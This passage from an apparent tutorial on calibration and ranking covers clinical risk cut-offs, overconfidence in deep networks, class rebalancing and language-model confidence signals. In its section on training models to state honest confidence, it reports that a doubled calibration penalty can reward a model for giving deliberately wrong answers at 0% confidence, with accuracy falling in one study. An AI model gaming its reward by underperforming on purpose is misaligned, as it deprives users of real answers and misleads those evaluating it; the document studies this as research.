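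For the overconfident model, doubling the log-odds lowers the cut-off from 16.7% to 3.8%. The second group's 15.5% is then high enough for treatment. The net benefit rises from 0.173 to 0.227, the same as with the true risks, so the model's ranking was already good enough.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also give a formula for what the error costs. If the true frequency among people with a given output is c and the cost-based cut-off is t, then the loss per person is

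(H + B) × |c − t|

when the miscalibrated output leads to the wrong decision, and zero otherwise. For the second group, with H = 1 and B = 5, this is 6 × (0.30 − 0.167) = 0.8. The first and third groups also get the wrong probabilities, but those errors cost nothing because they don't change anyone's treatment.

The heart-disease scores show the same thing. Framingham at 20% flagged 206 of every 1,000 men, and QRISK2 at 15% flagged 191. Each group included 27 men who later had a recorded cardiovascular event. Most of the gap between 206 and 110 comes from the scale of the Framingham score, and a higher cut-off would remove that part. The remaining difference of 15 men reflects QRISK2's better ranking. ADNEX understates risk, so its cut-off needs to be lowered instead. With costs that imply a 10% cut-off, Van Calster and colleagues found that 6% gave the lowest expected cost in their data.

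Neither remedy helps when one score covers people with different risks. At a cut-off of 16.7%, for instance, everyone in the screening model's 20% group is treated, including the 80 people whose risk is only 5%. This supports the tutorial's warning that, for individual decisions, calibration ensures a model is no worse than the defaults but not that it is much better.

Moving the cut-off also requires labelled cases from the population where the model will be used, and it corrects the decision for only one ratio of harm to benefit. If one woman would accept advanced surgery once her risk reaches 5% and another only at 40%, they need different cut-offs on the uncorrected score. Finding the right cut-off for every possible patient amounts to recalibration, because it requires working out the true frequency at every score.

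Some uses involve no cut-off, so moving one can't correct for poor calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give the example of a couple deciding whether to try IVF. If a model greatly overstates their chance of a live birth, it gives them false hope, however well it ranks couples. Combining a score with a test result also involves no cut-off.

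## Why do deep networks rank well and still misstate probabilities?

Many classification networks give the wrong probabilities even though most train on log loss, a proper loss. The main reason is that training minimizes the loss on a finite set of labelled cases, and that loss is lowest when the network gives each case's label a probability of 100%.

Two other causes have little to do with overfitting. Developers often change the mix of classes in the training data, which shifts every predicted probability. Also, some scores were never probabilities of the event.

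### Overconfidence from continued training

A network with two classes computes log-odds for each case and converts them to a probability. If it gives log-odds of m to the correct answer, the log loss for that case is

ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss on a training case falls as the network's log-odds for the correct label rise, but it never reaches zero. Once the network gets every training case right, these log-odds are all positive, so doubling them lowers the loss on every case. The network can do this by enlarging the weights in its last layer, which moves its probabilities closer to 0 or 1 but leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

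Suppose a network gives its chosen answer the same log-odds in every case and is right on all of its training cases but only 90% of new ones.

| Log-odds of chosen answer | Stated confidence | Loss on training cases | Loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The best log-odds for new cases would be 2.2, a confidence of 90%. Training pushes the log-odds higher because the training loss is still falling.

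Guo and colleagues gave this explanation in 2017 and saw the effect in a 110-layer network learning CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), both the test error and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. Further training then lowered the test error from 29% to 27% but raised the log loss, so the network's answers improved while its probabilities got worse.

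Guo and colleagues also found that calibration got worse when they used more layers, wider layers or batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training. It improved with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The weight decay result fits the explanation, since large log-odds usually need large weights, though they say they can't claim that any of these features causes miscalibration.

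In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) argue that networks are typically calibrated on their training data, and that the gap between training and test error limits how much worse their calibration can be on new data. The network in the table is an extreme case. Its near-total confidence is justified on the training cases, where it is always right, but is too high for new cases, because it gets 10% of them wrong.

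Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-100 and on a version in which some classes are rare. On the ordinary version, its accuracy was 73.9% and its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence, was 6.0 percentage points. On the version with rare classes, accuracy was 47.6% and the calibration error was 21.7 points, yet the AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. The two versions differ in both class balance and number of images, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

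### Two errors with different minima

Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error separately during training. They used *temperature scaling*, which has a single parameter, because searching for the best possible relabelling on a finite set of validation images would overfit badly. After each epoch, they multiplied the network's log-probabilities by a constant, converted the results back to probabilities that sum to 1, and chose the constant that gave the lowest loss. They used the remaining loss to estimate refinement error and the reduction in loss to estimate calibration error.

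When a ResNet-18 was trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, calibration error reached its minimum first, then rose while refinement error was still falling. The total loss was lowest at an epoch when neither error was at its minimum. Training without weight decay exaggerated the effect in this illustration.

This matters for *early stopping*, the common practice of keeping the version of a network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. If calibration error is already rising at that epoch, refinement error has not yet reached its minimum. Berta and colleagues propose keeping the epoch with the lowest refinement error and correcting the calibration afterwards. They tested this by training each network ten times for 300 epochs with weight decay.

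| Network and dataset | Test log loss, stopping on log loss | Test log loss, stopping on refinement error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |

Both columns give the loss after temperature scaling, so the difference comes from the choice of epoch. The gains are between 2% and 4%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, there was almost no gain. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 didn't improve either, and for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stopping on the Brier score worked just as well. On tabular data, the results were noisy for small datasets, and the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 cases. The improvement looks modest, but it confirms that the usual stopping rule gives up some refinement for better calibration, even though calibration is easier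 to fix later.

### The same split in logistic regression

The two minima can differ even in a model far simpler than a deep network. Berta and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance. Logistic regression gives each case log-odds z, which also follow a normal distribution within each class. Two numbers then describe the model:

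- s is the standard deviation of z within a class. Berta and colleagues call it the confidence level.
- a is the distance between the two classes' average z, measured in units of s. They call it the expertise level.

If the two averages lie symmetrically around zero, comparing the two normal curves at z shows that the correct log-odds for a case with output z are

(a/s) × z.

The model is therefore calibrated when s = a and overconfident when s is larger. Its ranking depends only on a, because multiplying all the log-odds by a constant changes s but not a. With a = 2, for example, the model is wrong about 16% of the time and has an AUC of 0.92, whatever s is. If s is 4, its log-odds are twice as large as they should be, and it assigns 94% to a case with a true probability of 80%.

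Training does not force s to equal a. Developers usually control overfitting in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and changing its strength changes both s and a. Berta and colleagues calculated the effect for datasets with very many cases and features. In one example, with half as many features as cases and a best achievable error rate of 10%, different penalties minimized calibration error and refinement error. Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling the log-odds lowered the log loss by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 cases closely matched the theory. In other settings, the reduction reached 25%.

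The theory also shows that the order of the two minima can reverse. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum first as the penalty is relaxed, as it did in the image networks. When a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error tends to reach its minimum first. Berta and colleagues suggest that some genomics problems may be like this, so it seems unsafe to assume that the best-ranking version of a variant classifier is the overconfident one.

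### Rebalancing rare classes

When an event is rare, developers often rebalance the training data so that positives make up a larger share of it. They may discard negatives (undersampling), duplicate positives (oversampling), or create artificial positives by interpolating between real ones, as the SMOTE method does. They may also give positives more weight in the loss.

Undersampling shows most simply what this does to probabilities. A model's odds for a case combine the evidence in its features with the base rate in the training data. If the true base rate is π and the developer trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, the prior odds change from π/(1 − π) to 1. All the model's odds are then too high by a factor of

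(1 − π)/π.

With a base rate of 10%, the factor is 9. A person with a true risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Weighting has the same effect. If each positive counts w times in the log loss, the expected loss for a case with true risk q is

−wq ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q). Every case's odds increase by the same factor, so in theory neither the ranking nor the AUC changes.

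In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained several kinds of model, including logistic regression, tree-based models and neural networks, on the original data and on data rebalanced so that the classes were equal in size. They tested every model on data with the original balance. One of their measures, the *calibration intercept*, is roughly the amount to add to a model's log-odds to correct its average prediction, so a negative intercept means that the model overstates risk. Under the formula above, the intercept after rebalancing should be −ln((1 − π)/π), and the results for undersampling are often very close to this value.

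| Task and model | Positives | Predicted intercept | Observed intercept | AUC, original → undersampled | Brier score, original → undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.027 → 0.184 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.089 → 0.212 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.098 → 0.183 |
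| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.144 → 0.216 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.158 → 0.168 |

On the original data, the intercepts of these five models were all within 0.2 of zero. Undersampling can severely distort the probabilities. In the first row, the undersampled model ranks people as well as before, but its Brier score is almost five times worse than the 0.038 that would result from telling everyone their risk was 4%.

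Across all datasets and models, the median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

Some models don't fit the simple formula. A gradient-boosting model for predicting death in intensive care within 48 hours had an intercept of −3.16 after undersampling, close to the predicted −3.03, but only −0.91 after oversampling. This may be because a flexible model can memorize duplicated patients instead of learning a higher base rate from them. SMOTE sometimes worsened the ranking too, lowering the AUC of one diabetes model from 0.84 to 0.73. Undersampling raised the AUC for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

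Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes and didn't test weighting in the loss. They recommend training on the original data and moving the cut-off if the model misses too many positives.

### Scores that were never probabilities of the event

Some models produce numbers that rank cases well without ever having learned from labels for the event. Protein language models are an important example for genetics. They train on large collections of natural protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. A common way to score a variant that replaces amino acid A with amino acid B is

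score = ln P(B | rest of the sequence) − ln P(A | rest of the sequence).

A score of −7 means that the model assigns B a probability about 1,100 times lower than A's at that position. Such scores can separate harmful variants from harmless ones because natural selection tends to remove harmful changes, so an amino acid that hardly ever appears at a position in related proteins is more likely to do damage there.

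But the model isn't trained on which variants cause disease, or on how common those variants are. P(B | rest of the sequence) may be well calibrated, but it is the probability of finding B at that position in a natural protein. A score of −7 therefore doesn't mean the odds are 1,100 to 1 that the variant is harmful.

This score is usually called a "log-likelihood ratio", which makes it easier to mistake for a measure of evidence. It compares how likely two amino acids are at one position. To measure evidence, we need a different likelihood ratio: how often a score of about −7 occurs among harmful variants, divided by how often it occurs among harmless ones. That ratio could be 3 or 30, and estimating it requires variants whose effects are already known.

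Older methods can have the same problem. A support vector machine, for instance, separates two classes with a boundary, and its raw score reflects how far a case lies from that boundary. Converting that distance into a probability requires a further step that uses labelled cases.

### When deep models are well calibrated

If repeated training on the same cases causes overconfidence, a network that sees each case only once should largely avoid it. Raising the log-odds too far increases the loss on the next batch, because those cases are new to the network, and training then lowers the log-odds again.

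Large models often learn this way during pretraining, in a single pass over a huge dataset. Berta and colleagues cite several reports that such models are approximately calibrated, including OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a particular task, often makes several passes over a much smaller dataset. They cite three more recent studies in which well-calibrated pretrained models tended to lose their calibration at this stage. (Reinforcement learning of language models can also disturb calibration.)

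Not all deep networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some newer image networks were much better calibrated than Guo's results would suggest. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer networks were more accurate but *underconfident*, meaning that they were right more often than their stated confidence implied.

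ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 9.4 percentage points. If it was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was only about 77%. An older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and a calibration error of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 1.6 points and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1, so most of ConvNeXt's error came from the scale of its confidence scores.

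Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Pretraining on a larger dataset can't be the whole explanation, because the older Vision Transformer had that too, and the newer networks had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet without becoming overconfident. Another candidate is training that discourages high confidence. One such technique, *label smoothing*, lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, for example, 90%. Minderer and colleagues found that it simply shifts a network's confidence, much as temperature scaling does, but without tuning the size of the shift to improve calibration. In Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing cut the calibration error from 21.7 to 9.2 points on the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes, but raised it from 6.0 to 11.0 on the ordinary version.

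The pattern on ImageNet didn't hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, with between 780 and about 109,000 images per dataset. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which use convolutions (filters that detect local patterns), were better calibrated and more accurate than the two transformers on all four datasets. When the team corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every network, whereas on ImageNet the newer networks' calibration had improved as corruption got worse. A network's calibration on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about its calibration after fine-tuning for a medical task.

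### Twenty-one classifiers on tabular data

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) is the widest comparison here, testing 21 classifiers on 30 tasks with tabular data rather than images. Manokhin later analysed the results by ranking quality and calibration. The table gives average ranks over 150 test folds, where 1 is best and 21 is worst.

| Model | Kind | AUC rank | Calibration rank |
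|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Pretrained network | 2.77 | 8.50 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 4.36 | 7.93 |
| TabPFN | Pretrained network | 5.19 | 8.57 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Boosted additive model | 5.39 | 6.39 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 6.93 | 13.23 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 9.07 | 16.65 |
| TabM | Neural network | 10.44 | 17.07 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 14.21 | 14.11 |
| Naive Bayes | Simple probability model | 15.10 | 18.31 |
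| Logistic regression | Linear model | 15.34 | 7.86 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Basic neural network | 16.18 | 16.03 |
| Support vector machine | Boundary-based model | 16.67 | 3.93 |
| K-nearest neighbours | Average of similar cases | 17.97 | 16.95 |

TabICL and TabPFN did well on both ranking and calibration. These networks are pretrained on many other tables and use a new table's labelled rows as context for their predictions, so they don't need to repeatedly adjust their weights to fit those rows. TabM does train on each new table. Of the 21 models, it had the median AUC rank and the second-worst calibration rank, although its position varied a lot between datasets. This contrast fits the overfitting explanation, but the study wasn't designed to test it.

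The kind of model doesn't reliably predict calibration either. CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost all build boosted trees, but they failed the statistical test of calibration in 40%, 81% and 97% of folds, respectively.

Manokhin and Grønhaug found that the basic neural network ranked cases better than the base-rate model but tended to have a worse log loss. Naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours had the same problem. In all three, bad probabilities more than cancelled the benefit of better ranking. K-nearest neighbours can give an outcome a probability of zero when none of the similar cases had it, so it can make the same serious mistake as the Korean solar-flare forecast.

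These ranks mostly reflect default settings, because Manokhin and Grønhaug didn't tune the models. They also prepared the data the same way for every model, for example by replacing missing numbers with zero. This probably hurt the basic neural network and k-nearest neighbours more than the tree-based models, which are less sensitive to the scale of each column. CatBoost, TabICL, TabPFN and the Explainable Boosting Machine were still among the best on a different calibration measure, which compares predictions with observed frequencies in bins, so their good calibration doesn't seem to depend on the choice of test.

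## Does a language model's confidence show which answers are wrong?

A language model's confidence usually gives some indication of which answers are wrong, but rarely enough to identify them reliably. The AUC here shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and results depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence.

### Three signals

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The first signal, *token probability*, uses these probabilities to measure confidence. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", its confidence can be the probability it gave "B". For a longer answer, researchers average the probabilities of its tokens, or ask the model whether the answer is correct and take the probability of "Yes".

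The second signal is *agreement*. Someone asks the model the same question, for example ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers match. The third is *stated confidence*, where the model writes a figure such as "90%" next to its answer. Stated confidence requires only one reply and no access to the model's probabilities, which many companies hide.

None of these measures has to equal the probability that an answer is correct. Token probability depends on wording as well as truth, because a model can split its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris". Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer.

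Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared token probability with stated confidence on the same answers, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They also varied the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability, which averaged 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer and 15% after the bare question. With the bare question, the calibration error was almost the same size but reflected underconfidence instead of overconfidence, and the AUC was much lower.

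*The First Token Knows* (2026) compared all three signals on factual questions, in three models of similar size.

| Study | Signal | AUC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang | Token probability, original prompt | 0.757 | 30.8 |
| Kim and Kang | Token probability, bare question | 0.568 | 30.9 |
| Kim and Kang | Stated confidence | 0.702 | 43.3 |
| *The First Token Knows* | Probabilities for the first token | 0.820 | – |
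| *The First Token Knows* | Agreement in meaning | 0.793 | – |
| *The First Token Knows* | Stated confidence | 0.700 | – |

Stated confidence ranks answers worse than a well-measured token probability in both studies, but the order can easily reverse, as in Kim and Kang's bare-question result.

There is less evidence on how well agreement is calibrated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested the three signals on 50 hard science questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31), but combining signals gave the lowest calibration error (13 points). With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

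### Good order, wrong numbers

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested how well token probability detects errors on seven tasks, including common-sense questions, school mathematics and trivia. For multiple-choice tasks, they divided the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all the allowed answers. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and calculated P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)).

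| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.810 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.1% | 0.749 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.786 | 15.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 0.792 | 11.1 |

These figures are averages over the seven tasks. On trivia questions without reference documents, Gemma 3 4B had an AUC of 0.775 and a calibration error of 41 points, so its confidence ranked answers fairly well but was a very inaccurate estimate of the probability that an answer was correct.

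Confidence was close to 0 where accuracy was low, then jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed some threshold. This makes a cut-off hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever Qwen3 4B's confidence fell below a chosen level. Raising that level from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those values.

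They then fine-tuned the model on labelled examples from the same seven tasks. The calibration error fell from 16.3 to 3.4 points and the AUC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Rescaling alone can't raise the AUC, so the model's confidence also carried more information about which answers were right. The same change of cut-off now moved the lookup rate from 2% to 84%, and looking up documents for 58% of questions achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy. Since the training and test questions came from the same tasks, these results don't show that the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

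### Why rewarding correct answers produces overconfidence

Most language models now go through *reinforcement learning* after pretraining. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on correctness, this training pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Suppose a model meets many similar questions where answer A is right 60% of the time, answer B is right 40% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A. Ordinary training minimizes log loss, which is lowest at p = 60%. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the expected reward is instead

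0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 100%. Any advantage for A, however small, keeps pushing p up. The model ends up choosing A every time with a token probability near 100%, and is right 60% of the time. Its agreement is near 100% too, because every repeated answer is A.

Stated confidence goes wrong for a different reason, which is that the reward doesn't depend on it. A model therefore loses no reward by writing "95%" after every answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained with eight different rewards. The reward for correctness alone tended to produce the most overconfidence.

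Xie and colleagues make a similar theoretical argument, but their experiment gives it only weak support. More reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.809, and *reduced* the calibration error from 16.3 to 13.5 points. They attribute the reduction to the model's accuracy rising closer to its already high confidence. The model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so this wasn't a clean before-and-after test. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes such a test, in which calibration got worse after post-training.

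### The cost of abstaining

Calibrating a language model's confidence would not be enough to remove its wrong answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that language models can have well-calibrated confidence and still be poor at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Most of the published AUCs they collected for factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85.

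They simulated what this means for a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low. The simulated model is wrong on 25% of questions. Confidence scores for right answers come from a distribution that leans towards 1, and scores for wrong answers from one that leans towards 0, with a lot of overlap. The share of answers that score above a cut-off t is

- 1 − t^1.8 for right answers
- (1 − t)^1.3 for wrong answers.

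The AUC is 0.71. Yona and colleagues then recalibrated the scores, so calibration errors play almost no part in the result.

To cut wrong answers from 25% of questions to 5%, the model can keep only a fifth of them. Solving (1 − t)^1.3 = 0.2 gives t = 0.71, which corresponds to a recalibrated confidence of about 82%. The share of right answers above that cut-off is 1 − 0.71^1.8, or 46%, so the formula says that the model discards 54% of its right answers. In the simulated sample of 25,000 answers, the figure was 52%. For 1,000 questions, that gives:

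| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 360 | 50 |
| Withheld | 390 | 200 |

About two thirds of the withheld answers were right. This is a consequence of calibration, because a calibrated model's answers at 75% confidence are right three times out of four. Withholding them loses three right answers for every wrong one it prevents.

The 5% is also a share of all questions. Of the 410 answers that the model still gives, 50 are wrong, or 12%. The formulas imply that lowering this share to 5% would leave the model with only about 3% of its right answers. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near 1. But a user who hears "a 5% error rate" would probably expect it to mean that 5% of the answers given are wrong.

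According to Yona and colleagues, the loss of right answers falls to about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. So the AUCs of around 0.8 that Xie and colleagues call strong are good enough for deciding when to look something up, where a false alarm leads to one unnecessary search, but not for removing most errors by having the model decline to answer.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models may never do much better, which Yona and colleagues call a conjecture. The three results they describe in detail include those for GPT-4 on medical questions and GPT-4o mini on short biographies, both now old models. They also discuss the objection that models may contain better information about truth than current methods can extract, but they doubt that this is true for the many rare facts a model might be asked about.

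They propose answering with a hedge instead of abstaining. The user then gets the 390 right answers but also the 200 wrong ones, and needs another source to tell them apart.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

The newest models differ widely in how closely their stated probabilities match whether their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked each model for the probability that its answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time.

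The benchmark uses the Brier score to measure calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can still fail to beat the guesser. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is bad, because a model that always states its own accuracy scores 0.25 at worst. The one human volunteer was right on 70.5% of questions and scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence separated right from wrong answers well.

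There are signs of progress on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models available in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also had better Brier scores than any June model. But a model whose average confidence matches its accuracy can still be overconfident or underconfident at particular confidence levels, and detecting AI-generated portraits is a narrow task.

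Extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's confidence estimates. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026), models stated their confidence before and after solving a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 34 points before solving to 47 after, and its AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

In the worst case, a model's confidence is poorly calibrated and also fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. Each model had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and state its confidence. The table gives accuracy and confidence for the basic version of the task, and the correlation between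 confidence and correctness across four versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Of the six models, only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the link was weak. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, confidence had no detectable relationship to whether an answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence still almost exactly matched its accuracy, as with the base-rate model in the earlier examples. For the other three models, higher confidence went with more errors, so sending the low-confidence answers to a human would mean checking the ones more likely to be right.

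The task is very narrow, as Lee stresses. It has three texts, one topic and one language, and the set is deliberately misleading because the youngest writer's answer is the most formal. The thousand or so sessions repeat the same three texts, so one text that a model gets wrong with high stated confidence every time can produce a negative correlation by itself. The correlations also treat the three matches in a session as separate results, although one wrong match forces another. The study had no human comparison. It shows that stated confidence can be useless or misleading in current models, but not how often this happens.

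### Training models to state honest confidence

A reward can include the stated confidence. One method, RLCR, gives a reward of

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when c = p. It then equals p², so the model gains from honest confidence and also from better answers.

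The balance between the two parts matters because a heavy penalty for inaccurate confidence can make a wrong answer score better than a real attempt. If the penalty counts double, a model that states its true chance of being right, p, has an expected score of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model can score 0 instead by giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. In theory, it should do this on every question it would probably get wrong.

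Tan and colleagues saw this happen in a small Qwen model. On a set of questions with some of the source documents removed, accuracy on hard questions was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the single penalty and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. The doubled penalty brought accuracy down to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but made hardly any difference on another, so a poorly chosen penalty doesn't always lower accuracy much.

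Even a sound reward can improve calibration without improving ranking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training. Reinforcement learning uses only what the model produces, and they prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. A model that almost never outputs "30%" therefore gets little chance to learn when it should. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUC didn't rise.

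Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which was 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question were right, the right ones got a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. They then balanced the data so that every target value was equally common.

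All the training was on mathematics. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUC, maths | Calibration error, maths | AUC, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 34.4 | 0.657 | 46.9 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.732 | 31.5 | 0.642 | 51.5 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 14.2 | 0.612 | 25.5 |
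| RLCR only | 0.824 | 14.5 | 0.694 | 31.2 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 8.6 | 0.713 | 18.2 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of question but lowered the AUC from 0.657 to 0.612. The original model was right on only 45% of those questions and far too confident, so lowering its confidence on every answer would reduce the calibration error without showing which answers were wrong. Anyone who compared the two models on calibration error alone would choose the one that is worse at flagging mistakes.

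Adding RLCR reversed the loss and gave the best result in every column. This is good evidence that training can improve both calibration and ranking. But on unfamiliar questions, the best model still had a calibration error of 18 points and an AUC near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues consider too low for abstention.

### What "I am 90% sure" tells a user

A language model's stated confidence of 90% doesn't by itself mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. As with any score, its strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the model gives that score to right answers divided by the rate at which it gives it to wrong ones.

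| | Says "90%" when right | Says "90%" when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, given "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 1.06 | 81% |
| Model B | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 5 | 95% |

Model A gives a confidence of 90% for almost every answer, so a user learns little from that score beyond the model's usual accuracy. When model B gives 90%, the score is strong evidence that its answer is right, and the actual chance is above 90%.

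Real models can also state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. The same confidence can also correspond to much lower accuracy on harder questions. After RLCR training, Wang and colleagues' model was 39 percentage points less accurate on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

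A model's stated confidence may also reflect something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence, then later showed them their answers and let them either commit to each one or reply "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, where its AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. Token probability predicted correctness better, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence added little once token probability was known.

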